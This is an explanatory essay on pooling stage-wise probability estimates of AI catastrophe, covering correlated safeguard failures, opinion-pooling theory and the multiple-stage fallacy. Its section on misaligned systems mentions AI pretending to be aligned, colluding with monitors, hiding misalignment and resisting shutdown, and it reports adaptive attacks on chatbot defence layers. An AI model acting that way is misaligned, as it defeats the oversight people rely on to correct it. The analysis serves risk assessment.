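In November 1999 an English jury convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two baby sons. A medical expert testifying for the prosecution put the chance of a cot death (the sudden, unexplained death of a baby) in a family like hers at 1 in 8,543. He squared this figure to get 1 in 73 million for two such deaths.

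The Royal Statistical Society (2001) publicly called this approach statistically invalid. Squaring the figure would be correct only if cot deaths within a family were independent, and nobody had presented evidence that they were. There were strong reasons to think they were not, because unknown genetic or environmental factors might put some families at higher risk, which would make a second death much more likely after a first. These factors play the same role as the difficulty of alignment in the example above. The society also rejected the defence that 1 in 73 million might be acceptable as a rough figure, because the error was probably very large and in one particular direction.

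The mathematics magazine Plus redid the calculation with a rough conditional probability of 1 in 100 for a second death. Multiplying this by the court's figure of 1 in 8,543 for the first death gives about 1 in 850,000, which is some 85 times as likely as 1 in 73 million. Plus also used a higher rate for the first death, 1 in 1,303, which gave about 1 in 130,000.

According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002), the judges who dismissed Clark's first appeal recognised flaws in the calculation but still seemed to accept it as showing how rare double cot deaths are.

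A second appeal succeeded in 2003. In *Clark, R v*, Lord Justice Kay (2003) said the main reason was that a pathologist had failed to disclose test results suggesting that one of the boys might have died of an infection. The court heard only brief argument about the statistics, but thought they would "in all probability" have been a separate reason to allow the appeal. Kay also noted that a programme gave advice and monitoring to parents who had lost a baby to cot death. This effort would have been wasted if the chance of two cot deaths in a family really were 1 in 73 million.

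In Clark's trial, multiplying probabilities as if the deaths were independent made an innocent explanation look almost impossible. The same mistake makes an AI catastrophe look less likely than it is if its stages share a common factor.

### Common-cause failure

Engineers often install several copies of a critical part so that the system keeps working if one breaks. A *common-cause failure* occurs when a single cause, such as a flood or a maintenance mistake repeated on each copy, disables several copies at once.

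The simplest way to allow for this is the *beta-factor model*, which assigns a fraction of each part's failures, called β, to a common cause. According to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, the model assumes that every part in the group fails when the common cause occurs, and it ignores the possibility that several parts fail independently at the same time.

Suppose a pump fails to start once in 100 attempts, and β is 10%. In the beta-factor model, the common cause then disables all the pumps once in 1,000 attempts, whether there are two, three or ten. If failures were independent, two pumps would fail together once in 10,000 attempts and three pumps once in a million.

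The model can be too pessimistic because a real common cause may leave some of the parts working. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission acknowledges that uncertainties in modelling common causes can lead to overestimates of the risk. A committee that has just learned about dependence could make the same mistake by assuming that all the safeguards would fail together.

Common-cause failure differs from the state-of-knowledge correlation in the valve example. Those valves failed independently, but the engineer did not know how often. Better data would reduce that correlation, whereas a flood would disable both pumps even if the engineer knew every failure rate exactly. A lab may face both problems. Uncertainty about how difficult alignment is resembles uncertainty about the valves' failure rate, and a software fault that switches off monitoring and access limits together resembles the flood.

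### Do AI safeguards fail together?

Labs often defend their safety plans by pointing to several layers of protection. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this argument depends on the layers failing independently. Ten layers that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together one time in 10 billion if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if their failures were perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the layers would add no protection.

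To see which case is closer to reality, Dung and Mai checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Three techniques fit easily into how companies now build models: training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three were vulnerable to the same five conditions. Other techniques shared fewer weaknesses. Debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, and representation engineering, which changes a model's internal representations, were mostly vulnerable to different conditions. But six of the seven techniques were vulnerable if a system generalised from its alignment training in dangerous ways.

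Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory. It is based on their reading of the literature and includes no failure rates, so it can't be used to calculate a joint probability. It also covers only techniques for making a system aligned, not monitoring. It therefore mostly concerns how likely misalignment is in the three-stage chain, and it gives a lab that uses several training techniques a reason not to multiply their failure rates.

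Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often safeguards fail together. The safeguards check each action an AI agent proposes, such as deleting a database, before the agent can carry it out. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have stopped. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed 1.1% of those actions. In the test, both missed 5.2%, so when one judge missed a dangerous action, the other missed it about half the time.

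A judge combined with a list of fixed text rules did much better. The rules alone missed 13.4%, and the two together missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. This is probably because the rules work in a completely different way from the judges, though the 1.3% comes from only seven missed actions. An independent layer can still be weak, and the rules missed just over half of a set of actions from an area they had not targeted.

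Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven layers meant to stop chatbots from giving harmful answers, using attacks that adapted to the defences. The attacks succeeded for about 2% of harmful requests with all seven layers in place, and for 57% without the strongest layer. Testing the other six layers one at a time had suggested 47%, the share of requests for which every layer failed in its own test. That estimate already allowed for overlap between the layers' failures, but the layers also interfered with one another when run together. Both chatbots were small models from 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about a leading lab's current safeguards, but the gap between 47% and 57% is a reason to test a whole set of safeguards together.

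In both papers, much of the dependence came from some cases being harder than others for every layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that, for most pairs of layers, adjusting for the difficulty of each request removed 71% of the correlation. Yang's estimate for pairs of AI judges was 32% to 62%, depending on how he measured difficulty and counted misses. Because difficulty is a common factor, a lab that multiplied its layers' average failure rates would make the same mistake that turns 36.5% into 12.5%.

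### Misaligned systems and their safeguards

These experiments measured dependence among safeguards, which affects a lab's estimate for that one stage. The safeguards may also depend on the misalignment stage, because a misaligned system, unlike a faulty pump, may try to defeat them. Dung and Mai discuss two ways this could happen. A system could pretend to be aligned until people can no longer stop it, or it could collude with the AI systems meant to monitor it. They describe both as hypotheses, with some tentative evidence for the first.

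If the argument is right, tests on well-behaved systems provide little evidence about the probability used in the chain rule, which is the probability that safeguards fail given that the system is misaligned. Suppose a lab's safeguards miss 2% of the dangerous mistakes an aligned system makes, but fail 40% of the time against a misaligned system that is trying to evade them. If there is a 10% chance that the system is misaligned, the overall failure rate is 5.8%. The probability that the system is misaligned and the safeguards fail is 10% × 40%, or 4%, but using the overall failure rate instead of the 40% gives 0.58%. A lab that had tested only aligned systems couldn't even calculate the 5.8%, because it wouldn't know the 40% rate. It would use 2% and get 0.2%.

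Some misaligned systems would be hard to stop, but others might pursue the wrong aims clumsily and give themselves away. A lab's estimate of the chance that safeguards fail should cover both kinds, weighted by how likely each is.

One stage can also make the next less likely. Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* uses the example of drawing two cards from a pack. The chance that the first is an ace is 1 in 13, but if it is, the chance that the second is also an ace falls to 1 in 17, so multiplying 1 in 13 by itself would overstate the chance of drawing two aces.

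Something similar could happen if early failures prompt people to act. A lab that discovers a dangerous capability might restrict access to the system and add monitoring, which would make its safeguards less likely to fail. Dung and Mai suggest keeping some alignment methods in reserve for this reason. If AI systems started resisting shutdown, for example, developers could switch to a training method that made resistance less likely.

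This kind of correction requires someone to notice the problem in time to respond. That seems realistic for dangerous capabilities, which a lab can test for before it takes the planned step. It is less realistic for misalignment, because a deceptive system would hide it, and there may be no second attempt if the step is irreversible. So the argument for correction is strongest for the link between capability and the later stages, while the argument that the stages make each other worse is strongest for the link between misalignment and safeguards.

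The point at which a system counts as misaligned also affects how much correction should lower the estimate for failed safeguards. If the committee counts only misalignment that is still there when the lab takes the step, then problems found and fixed earlier already lower the estimate for misalignment. Nobody will have noticed most of the remaining cases, so the safeguards team gets no warning of those. Lowering the safeguards estimate as well would count the same correction twice.

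## Agreement on the total without agreement on the stages

Stage pooling can give a group a risk estimate that none of its members accepts. Suppose two new labs assess a chain with only two stages, dangerous capability and failed safeguards. Lab A gives the stages 0.9 and 0.1, because it expects the system to be dangerous but trusts its safeguards. Lab B gives them 0.1 and 0.9, because it doubts that the system will be dangerous but thinks safeguards would almost certainly fail if it were. Both labs put the risk of catastrophe at 9%, so bottom-line pooling gives 9%. Stage pooling averages the estimates to 0.5 at each stage, which gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. Using the geometric mean of odds gives the same result, because it is also 0.5 at each stage.

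The obvious argument for acting on 9% is that nobody on the panel believes 25%. If the agreed limit were 10%, both labs would approve the step, but a committee using stage pooling would block it because of an estimate that both consider far too high. The committee also doesn't need to know which lab is right, because the risk is 9% if either lab is right about both stages.

On the other side, the labs share no reason for thinking the step is safe. Lab A relies on safeguards that lab B expects to fail, and lab B relies on the system lacking a capability that lab A expects it to have. Their agreement would also disappear if testing showed that the system was dangerous, with lab A putting the risk at 10% and lab B at 90%.

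The two numbers come from different assumptions about who might be right:

| Right about capability | Right about safeguards | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A | Lab A | 9% |
| Lab B | Lab B | 9% |
| Lab A | Lab B | 81% |
| Lab B | Lab A | 1% |

Stage pooling averages all four rows, and the 81% accounts for about 20 of the average's 25 percentage points. Bottom-line pooling uses only the top two rows.

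Whether to give the other two rows any weight depends on where the labs' opinions come from. Suppose lab A has run training experiments that lab B hasn't seen, while lab B has spent a year breaking safeguards like lab A's. Each lab then knows most about the stage that worries it, and even 25% is too low. But the labs might hold rival theories of AI progress. Lab A might expect dangerous systems to come from familiar methods, which its safeguards are suited to, while lab B thinks only an unfamiliar method could produce them and that today's safeguards wouldn't work on it. In that case each lab's two estimates should be kept together, and 9% is reasonable.

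A committee that can't tell which situation it is in could assign a probability to each, as in the three-lab example. With a limit of 10%, it would have to refuse the step if it thought there was more than a 1 in 16 chance that the labs' errors at the two stages were unrelated.

### Spurious unanimity

The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin (2015) calls this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity", in which people reach the same conclusion for conflicting reasons. His paper *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, criticizes the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone in a society prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too.

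Mongin imagines a poor country with old traditions whose people all want a bridge to a rich, fast-changing neighbour. Some expect the bridge to bring in many foreign goods and ideas, and hope this will end what they see as a backward way of life. The others love that way of life, and want the bridge because they expect it to add a little convenience and change nothing important. Mongin argues that an international organisation shouldn't treat this agreement as a reason to pay for the bridge, because a preference alone is not a reason and the reasons behind this one contradict each other.

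The agreement on 9% has the same structure, since each lab rejects the other's grounds for it. Mongin's argument therefore weakens the case for 9%, but it doesn't support 25%. He says that spurious unanimity leaves an outside observer without a determinate answer, not that it commits the observer to the opposite view.

This argument is also weaker than it seems, because people who agree on a stage's probability may disagree about the reasons for it. Two labs might both give failed safeguards a probability of 0.5, one because it distrusts the monitoring and the other because it distrusts the access limits. Stage pooling would still count this as agreement. Mongin concedes that whether unanimity is spurious depends on what counts as a person's reasons. His analysis settles this with decision theory's separation of beliefs from desires, but a committee has no comparable basis for stopping at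 three stages instead of thirty.

Mongin also gives an example in which a group should reject a probability judgement that all its members share. Two people each draw a ball from an urn, look at it in secret and put it back. Everyone knows the urn holds many black balls and a few white ones. An observer asks each of them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn was even (zero or two).

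Suppose that one ball in twenty is white. Someone who draws a white ball knows that the total is even only if the other person also drew white, and so answers 5%. Someone who draws a black ball answers 95%. If both people answer 5%, any average of their answers is also 5%, but the observer can infer that both drew white balls and that the total is therefore certain to be even.

The labs could be in a similar position if each had evidence that the other lacked. *Bayesian Group Belief* (2010) derives a rule for such cases that multiplies people's independent information instead of averaging their opinions. The rule's result can differ from a belief that everyone shares. The urn example stops working if the two people hear each other's answers, because each can then work out what the other drew. The example is therefore a poor match for labs that have already studied each other's evidence and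 still disagree.

### The discursive dilemma

Courts face a yes-or-no version of the same problem. *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List 2002) describes three judges deciding whether a defendant broke a contract. The defendant is legally liable if and only if he did a certain thing and had a contractual duty not to do it.

| | Did he do it? | Did he have a duty not to? | Is he liable? |
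|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's opinions are consistent, but the majority opinions in the bottom row contradict the law that all three accept. Legal scholars call this the *doctrinal paradox*, while philosophers usually call it the *discursive dilemma* because it can arise in any group that has to give reasons for its decisions.

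The judges can resolve this in two simple ways. In the *premise-based procedure*, they vote on the two conditions and deduce the verdict from the results, so the defendant is liable. In the *conclusion-based procedure*, they vote only on the verdict, so he is not liable. Stage pooling resembles the first procedure, and bottom-line pooling resembles the second.

With three conditions, the premise-based procedure can produce a verdict that every judge rejects. List gives a table in which each judge denies a different condition, so two out of three accept each condition but nobody accepts the conclusion. Similarly, in the AI case mentioned earlier, each of three labs rules out a different stage. If each lab is also certain that the other two stages will happen, the average probability of each stage is two thirds, and stage pooling gives a risk of about 30%.

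List calculated how often a group judging two conditions would run into the paradox. If each person is equally likely to hold any of the four consistent sets of opinions, the chance is 9.4% for a group of three and approaches 25% as the group grows.

### Which voting procedure finds the truth

Supporters of the premise-based procedure often argue that it brings a group's reasons into the open, where others can challenge them. Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz asked instead how often each procedure gets the answer right. In their model in *Democracy and Argument*, a university department decides whether a colleague deserves a permanent post, which requires both good teaching and good research. Each voter has the same chance, above one half, of judging each quality correctly. Errors are independent, both between voters and between one voter's judgments of the two qualities.

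The premise-based procedure is better at reaching the right answer for the right reasons. It needs one majority that is right about teaching and another that is right about research, while the conclusion-based procedure needs a single majority that is right about both.

If only the final answer matters, the conclusion-based procedure, in which people vote directly on the conclusion, is sometimes more accurate. It does better when there are few voters, their competence is low, and the two conditions are unlikely to both hold. A voter who is wrong about one condition can still correctly reject the conclusion, and this procedure benefits more from such lucky mistakes.

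A panel of labs is small, and the questions it faces are hard. Applying the model to three voters who are each right 60% of the time gives these chances of a correct decision:

| What is true | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 42% | 30% |
| Only one holds | 77% | 85% |
| Neither holds | 88% | 93% |

If each condition has an even chance of holding, the conclusion-based procedure is right 73% of the time overall and the premise-based procedure 71%. The top row matters most to a committee worried about catastrophe. If the conditions are stages, the premise-based procedure catches more of the real catastrophes but also raises more false alarms. The overall percentages give both kinds of mistake equal weight, which is a poor way to judge an irreversible step. Bovens and Rabinowicz leave the severity of different mistakes to further work.

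The two procedures can give very different results in large groups. A voter who is right 60% of the time about each of two true conditions accepts both only 36% of the time, so a large group voting on the conclusion will almost certainly reject it. List shows that when both conditions hold, the conclusion-based procedure becomes reliable in large groups only if each voter's chance of being right about each condition exceeds the square root of one half, about 71%, while the premise-based procedure requires only a chance above 50%.

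These results only partly apply to pooled probabilities. When people vote on whether several conditions all hold, a majority that accepts the whole also accepts each part, so the premise-based procedure accepts the conclusion whenever a direct vote on it would. But when probabilities are averaged, stage pooling can give a lower figure than pooling overall estimates, as when it lowered the estimate from 6.4% to 2.6%.

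The models also assume that a person who is wrong about one condition is no more likely to be wrong about the other. List warns that his results depend heavily on this assumption. If each voter is either right about both conditions or wrong about both, the two procedures always agree. The voting models therefore give little support to the 2.6%, since the labs' errors in that example may well be linked. They are more relevant to labs with opposed reasons, provided those labs' errors at different stages are unrelated.

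### Premise-based pooling of probabilities

Franz Dietrich and Christian List (2017) extended the premise-based idea from votes to probabilities in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*. They separate basic events, such as rain and heat, from derived events that combine them, such as "rain or heat". The group first pools its members' probabilities for the basic events, which serve as premises, and the results then constrain its probabilities for all other events.

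The central requirement, *independence on premises*, is that a group's probability for a premise should depend only on its members' probabilities for that premise. The earlier demand applied this to all events. Dietrich and List give three reasons for the narrower requirement. First, if people form opinions about premises and derive their other opinions from them, those other opinions add nothing relevant. Second, the requirement allows a group to reason from premises to conclusions, as a rational person would. Third, one can define a premise as an event for which the requirement is desirable.

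The last of these makes the requirement true by definition, but doesn't help a committee choose its premises. The appeal to how people form opinions is more useful because a committee could check it. The description fits a lab that estimates the stages and multiplies them, but not one that starts from an overall sense of the danger and picks stage estimates to match. For the second lab, the overall estimate is arguably the basic one.

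Whether the theory requires averaging depends on which shared certainties the group must preserve. Suppose a committee takes the three stages as its premises, restated as plain events, and no premise logically implies or excludes any combination of the others. If the committee must adopt every certainty its members share, including those about combinations of events, it has to use a linear pool (a weighted average of members' probabilities) with the same weights for each premise. If it must preserve only shared certainties about single premises, or about one premise given another, the pooling need only be *neutral*, with one formula for every premise, and that formula need not be an average. If it must preserve only shared certainties about single premises, even neutrality is optional.

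The argument for linear averaging of the premises therefore needs a requirement that stage pooling can violate. When each of three labs rules out a different stage, all three are certain that no catastrophe will happen. Under the strongest requirement, the group must be certain too, but stage pooling gives a 30% probability of catastrophe. Dietrich and List offer the weaker requirements partly because agreement about a derived event might be spurious in Mongin's sense.

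With yes-or-no judgements, similar requirements lead to dictatorship, where one member's opinions decide everything. Mongin (2008) blames a theorem of this kind on the unanimity requirement and thinks independence on premises is defensible. Dietrich and List keep both requirements without dictatorship because probabilities allow compromises that yes-or-no answers do not.

Dietrich and List's theory still doesn't settle whether the opposed labs should act on 9% or 25%. Suppose both labs think the stages are independent, so that lab A's 0.1 and lab B's 0.9 for failed safeguards apply whether or not the system is dangerous. Linear pooling with equal weights gives each stage a probability of 0.5. The probability that both happen could then be anything from zero to 50%, depending on how they are correlated. Dietrich and List either take that correlation from an outside assumption or pool the members'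 views about it separately. Both labs think it is zero, which leads to 25%. To get 9%, the committee would have to adopt a correlation of −0.64, which neither lab believes.

Most stage estimates also differ from the premises in this theory because they are conditional probabilities, such as the chance of heat if it rains, whereas the premises are events, such as heat. The results on linear and neutral pooling don't directly cover conditional probabilities.

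### What happens to independence

In the two-lab case, it seems reasonable for the group to give each stage the average probability of 0.5, and also to treat the stages as independent and put the total at 9%, as both labs do. No answer can meet all three conditions, because two independent stages at 0.5 give a total of 25%. Bottom-line pooling with the linear pool gives up independence, and stage pooling gives up the agreed total. The group could keep both independence and the total by giving each stage a probability of 0.3, but that would favour the more reassuring opinion at each stage, which is lab B's on capability and lab A's on safeguards.

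Pennock and Wellman's *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) credits a 1903 paper by Yule with the observation that averaging people's probabilities can hide an independence they agree on. It also cites proofs, including one by Lehrer and Wagner, that a linear pool can't preserve every agreed independence unless one person gets all the weight.

Switching to another pooling rule only partly helps. The geometric rule preserves agreed independence between two events if the committee applies it to all four combinations of their happening or not happening, which gives 25% for the opposed labs. Applying it only to "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" gives 9%. Applying it to three outcomes (no dangerous capability, a dangerous system that the safeguards stop, and catastrophe) gives 19%.

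Genest and Wagner proved that once there are at least five possible outcomes, no pooling rule that meets two modest conditions can preserve every independence that the members agree on. The conditions are that no single person dictates the result, and that the relative probability of two outcomes in the pooled opinion depends only on what people think about those two outcomes. Pennock and Wellman show that the problem remains if the group cares only about independence between the basic events and also requires the pooled opinion to match any opinion that all members fully share.

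These theorems weaken one defence of stage pooling. Its supporters can say that 25% respects the labs' shared belief that the stages are independent, but they can't make preserving such beliefs a general principle without giving up other properties that most people want from a pooling rule. Someone who prefers 9% can reply that the negative correlation reflects only the committee's uncertainty about which lab is right, not a claim about cause and effect.

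### Pooling conditional probabilities

Pennock and Wellman also studied a method very close to stage pooling. A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of events with arrows from each event to the events it directly influences. Each event has a table of its probabilities given the events that point to it. The three-stage chain is a small Bayesian network, and stage pooling averages the labs' table entries one at a time.

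In their example, one expert gives event X a probability of 0.2, and gives event Y a probability of 0.4 if X happens and 0.6 if it doesn't. The other expert gives 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3. Averaging their answers at each stage makes the probability of both events 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. If the experts keep the same opinions but state the probability of Y first, then the probability of X given Y, averaging at each stage gives 33%. The experts' own probabilities for both events are 8% and 64% in either order, so bottom-line pooling with the linear pool, which averages those two figures, always gives 36%.

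Using medians or unequal weights at each stage, instead of a simple arithmetic average, won't remove the problem, because it affects other pooling rules too. Pennock and Wellman prove that no rule can at once pool each table entry separately, give the same result whatever the order of the events, match any opinion that all the experts fully share, and avoid making one expert a dictator.

A committee can avoid contradicting itself by fixing the order of the stages in advance. It makes sense to ask about safeguards last, because they act on a system that already exists. The order of the other two stages is less clear. The committee could ask whether the system will be dangerously capable and then whether a dangerous system would be misaligned, or first whether it will be misaligned and then whether a misaligned system would be dangerously capable. A consistent lab's answers would imply the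 same overall risk in either order, but the stage-pooled figure could change.

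## The multiple-stage fallacy

Critics often accuse forecasters who estimate a risk by multiplying stage probabilities of the *multiple-stage fallacy*, the alleged error of making an event look improbable by splitting it into many stages and multiplying moderate probabilities. The charge matters for both ways of pooling, because stage pooling always multiplies stage probabilities and a lab may have done the same in private to reach its overall estimate.

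### Trump's six stages

In August 2015 the American election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. As Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts, Silver listed six stages Trump would have to pass, from a crowded "Free-for-all" to an "Endgame" at the party convention. He thought Trump had at best a 50% chance at each stage. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1 in 64, or about 1.6%.

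By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six stages. On Silver's figures he then had at most a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 75%, and he went on to win it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made Silver's forecast a leading example of the fallacy. Arbital concedes that a low figure might have been reasonable in August, since Trump's success surprised many people. The mistake was more likely in the last two stages. If Trump got through the first four, he was probably a much stronger candidate than Silver had believed, so his chances at the remaining stages should have been higher.

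The market price is imperfect evidence for this. By late March traders knew how many delegates Trump had, whereas Silver could only suppose that Trump would get that far. Even if we use the 75% for Silver's last two stages combined, his overall estimate rises only from 1.6% to 4.7%.

Silver's explanation was different. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes him saying "we made a big mistake" and that the early forecasts did not come from a statistical model. His team had compared Trump to Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, whom Morris (2016) calls flimsy candidates. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agreed that the lack of a model was a problem and added that the data had pointed to Trump for a long time. Wang also discusses a suggestion that Silver should have started from 10–12%. With 75% for the last two stages combined, that would require 60–63% for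 each of the first four. By this calculation, weak updating lowered Silver's estimate by a factor of 3, and pessimism about the early stages lowered it by a further factor of 2 to 2.6. His forecast is therefore a less pure example of the fallacy than its fame suggests.

### What the objection claims

The general argument is that people update too little when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened, avoid probabilities near 0 and 1, and overlook other routes to the same outcome. Arbital adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages. Yudkowsky concluded that forecasters should give up the method altogether, and called it "a doomed methodology".

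The chain rule is a theorem, so a lab with accurate conditional estimates can multiply twenty of them and get the right answer. Some people took the name to mean that multiplying is itself the mistake, which led to jokes about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the false belief that the chain rule is false. The objection instead depends on evidence that people make errors in their estimates, and that these errors make the product too low.

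### Updating too little

Yudkowsky's other example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that later technology will revive them. Kaufman had listed the things that could go wrong and multiplied the probabilities of avoiding each one. Kaufman (2016) replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that each of his estimates already assumed that nothing earlier on the list had gone wrong. For instance, he had given a low probability to his brain being too expensive to simulate, because a society able to attempt it would probably have very cheap computers.

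But Kaufman accepted that it is hard to imagine three surprising events and then reason as if you had watched them happen. He thought this was a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

Joe Carlsmith suggested a partial remedy while answering criticism of his six-premise argument. If one underlying cause drives several stages, the forecaster should make that cause a premise. In Trump's case, that premise might be that he was a very effective campaigner.

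Suppose there was a 10% chance that Trump was an exceptional campaigner who would pass each stage with probability 0.9, and a 90% chance that he was an ordinary outsider who would pass each with probability 0.4. His chance of passing any single stage, taken alone, is then 45%, which is lower than Silver's figure. Multiplying 45% across all six stages gives 0.8%, but his correct chance of passing all six is 5.7%. After four successes, his chance of passing the last two is 64%. Someone more sceptical than Silver about every stage could therefore have reached a higher total and come much closer to the market's estimate in March.

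The equivalent cause for AI is less clear. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) that if the first one or two surprising stages happen, some common force has probably produced them and will make the later ones likely too. Carlsmith agreed, and suggested a sudden jump in AI capabilities or general incompetence in society as candidates. But he saw little connection between how easy alignment is and either how soon advanced AI arrives or how well society responds. He thought the best candidate for linking these was that "Eliezer is right about stuff".

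That common factor is unusual because it concerns which forecasters to trust. Suppose a trader loses money betting against three unrelated companies on three successive days. She may still find her reasons for betting against a fourth convincing, but she should be more hesitant, because the market has been right three times when she was wrong. Similarly, a forecaster who thought dangerous capability and misalignment unlikely, and then imagines both happening, should give more weight to people who expected them, even if their reasons still seem weak. Few people can do this when the events are only imagined, because it means leaning towards conclusions they cannot derive from their own view of the world.

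Kaufman's best evidence for multiplying comes from online business. Companies routinely estimate what share of visitors will become customers by estimating each step toward a purchase, and he reports that this works much better than guessing the overall rate. But a company can count how many of the people who reached its payment page went on to pay, so it can make conditional estimates without having to imagine that the earlier steps happened. No lab has a comparable record of how its safeguards perform against dangerous, misaligned systems.

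### Avoiding extreme probabilities

Soares argues that if someone tries to look reasonably uncertain about every stage, the overall probability tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ for n stages, whatever the subject. That is about 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's estimate was about 5%, and Soares suspects that it mostly reflected the method.

Splitting a stage in two is a simple way to check for the fallacy. If the original stage has a probability of 0.5, the two new estimates must still multiply to 0.5, for instance at 0.71 each. A forecaster who says 0.5 for both has halved the total without learning anything. Soares tried something similar on himself. His quick estimates implied a 77% chance of catastrophe with a three-stage version of Carlsmith's argument and 69% with the six-stage version. He took the drop as a sign that he had not fully escaped the problem either, although rounding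 in such quick estimates could account for some of it.

Guarding against overconfidence is usually a good forecasting habit, but it can make the fallacy worse. After Trump's first four successes, a market price of 75% implied probabilities of about 80% for winning enough delegates and 90% for getting through the convention. Arbital points out that readers who know the research on overconfidence would have distrusted such high figures. A panel member who wanted a low total could exploit this caution by adding stages that are almost certain. If three extra stages should each get 0.99 but cautious labs give them 0.9, the total falls by 27% instead of 3%.

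The avoidance of extremes does not always lower the answer, however. Suppose a forecaster pulls every estimate one fifth of the way towards one half, so that 0.9 becomes 0.82 and 0.1 becomes 0.18:

| Correct stage probabilities | Correct total | Total after the pull |
|---|---|---|
| Six stages at 0.9 | 53% | 30% |
| Three stages at 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Six stages at 0.9 and one at 0.1 | 5.3% | 5.5% |

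The pull lowers the total when the stages are likely and raises it when they are unlikely. In the last row, a single unlikely stage offsets six likely ones. You therefore need some idea of the correct probabilities to know which way this bias has moved a lab's estimate. Soares believes that nearly every stage is close to certain, so he expects caution to produce estimates that are too low. Someone who thinks misalignment is very unlikely has just as much reason to expect them to be too high.

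### Routes outside the chain

Leaving out other routes does have a fixed direction. The total risk is

P(catastrophe) = P(all the stages happen) + P(catastrophe by any other route),

and the last term cannot be negative. A lab that reports only the chain will therefore report too little whenever another route exists.

Silver's sixth stage, surviving a fight at the convention, illustrates the problem. Trump avoided that fight by winning enough delegates in the fifth stage. If the sixth stage had been unnecessary from the start, Silver's figures would have given 3.1% instead of 1.6%. Yudkowsky did not think this played a critical part in the forecast.

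Kaufman argued in his defence that cryonics has only one serious route to revival. He had assumed that anyone reviving him would scan his brain and run it on a computer. They might repair his body instead, but the chemicals used in freezing are so toxic that he put the chance of this below 0.1%.

Carlsmith also doubted that his premises left out much of the risk. Almost any scenario in which AI permanently takes power from humanity includes the stages of enormous damage and loss of control. The gaps he could see were cases where people build dangerous systems without strong incentives to do so, or mishandle alignment even though it is easy. Including these cases would double his total if they made up half of the risk, but he did not think their share was close to that.

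Weak updating can cause a much larger error than that. In the six-stage version of the earlier common-factor example, ignoring the updates made the answer 17 times too low. Nearly every AI takeover would have to include the later stages of an argument like Carlsmith's, so there is a good case that weak updating is the larger danger for such arguments.

The comparison changes if the chain covers only some of the outcomes the decision-maker cares about. The three-stage chain for the labs requires misalignment, so it excludes catastrophes in which an obedient system helps someone build a biological weapon. That is fine if the committee's 5% limit applies only to catastrophes caused by misaligned AI. But if the limit applies to every catastrophe the planned step might cause, the probability of the excluded catastrophes could be larger than the probability calculated from the chain.

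### Listing what must go right

Soares also objected that Carlsmith had broken catastrophe, rather than survival, into stages. This makes catastrophe look like the outcome that needs many things to happen, but one could just as well list everything that must happen for humanity to survive. If survival has six requirements, and each has a probability of 0.8 given that the earlier ones are met, the chance of meeting them all is 26%.

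Soares gave an example with three requirements, all of which had to be met for humanity to survive: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and handles it competently. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. He stressed that these were not his own numbers. Carlsmith's report also included a version phrased in terms of survival, but there humanity survived if any one premise failed, so moderate estimates still pushed the answer towards safety.

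*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* describes the same contrast. Carlsmith treats catastrophe as the result of six conditions that must all hold, while Soares lists several conditions, any of which could cause it.

Thinking about success also helps people plan for situations in which they expect to succeed. People who picture one AI system going wrong can easily forget that lasting safety requires every developer, including those that don't exist yet, to avoid disaster. This matters less for a committee judging a single planned step by known companies.

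But a success-first list can go wrong in the same ways. Its items may not be necessary. If alignment turned out to be very easy, for example, humanity might not need 20 years to prepare. The items may also depend on one another. A team that has already prevented several problems is more likely to prevent the next, so later requirements should get higher probabilities. A long list can also make the overall probability too low if the forecaster avoids numbers close to 1. If safety has 24 requirements and she gives each 0.95, the chance of success is only 29%. To reach 90%, she would have to give each about 0.996, which most people would hesitate to do.

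An argument that offers many separate routes to catastrophe can exaggerate the risk in the same way. Suppose there are ten independent routes, each with a 1% probability of leading to catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 9.6%. If a forecaster pulls each estimate a fifth of the way towards 50%, as in the table, the combined chance rises to 68%. People who argue like this rarely put a number on each route, which makes the error harder to spot than in a chain.

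Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.8 to each of six stages leading to catastrophe, and also to each of six requirements for survival. Multiplying each list gives 26% for catastrophe and 26% for survival. If those are the only possible outcomes, the two figures should add up to 100%, not 52%, so at least one list must be wrong, but the arithmetic can't show which.

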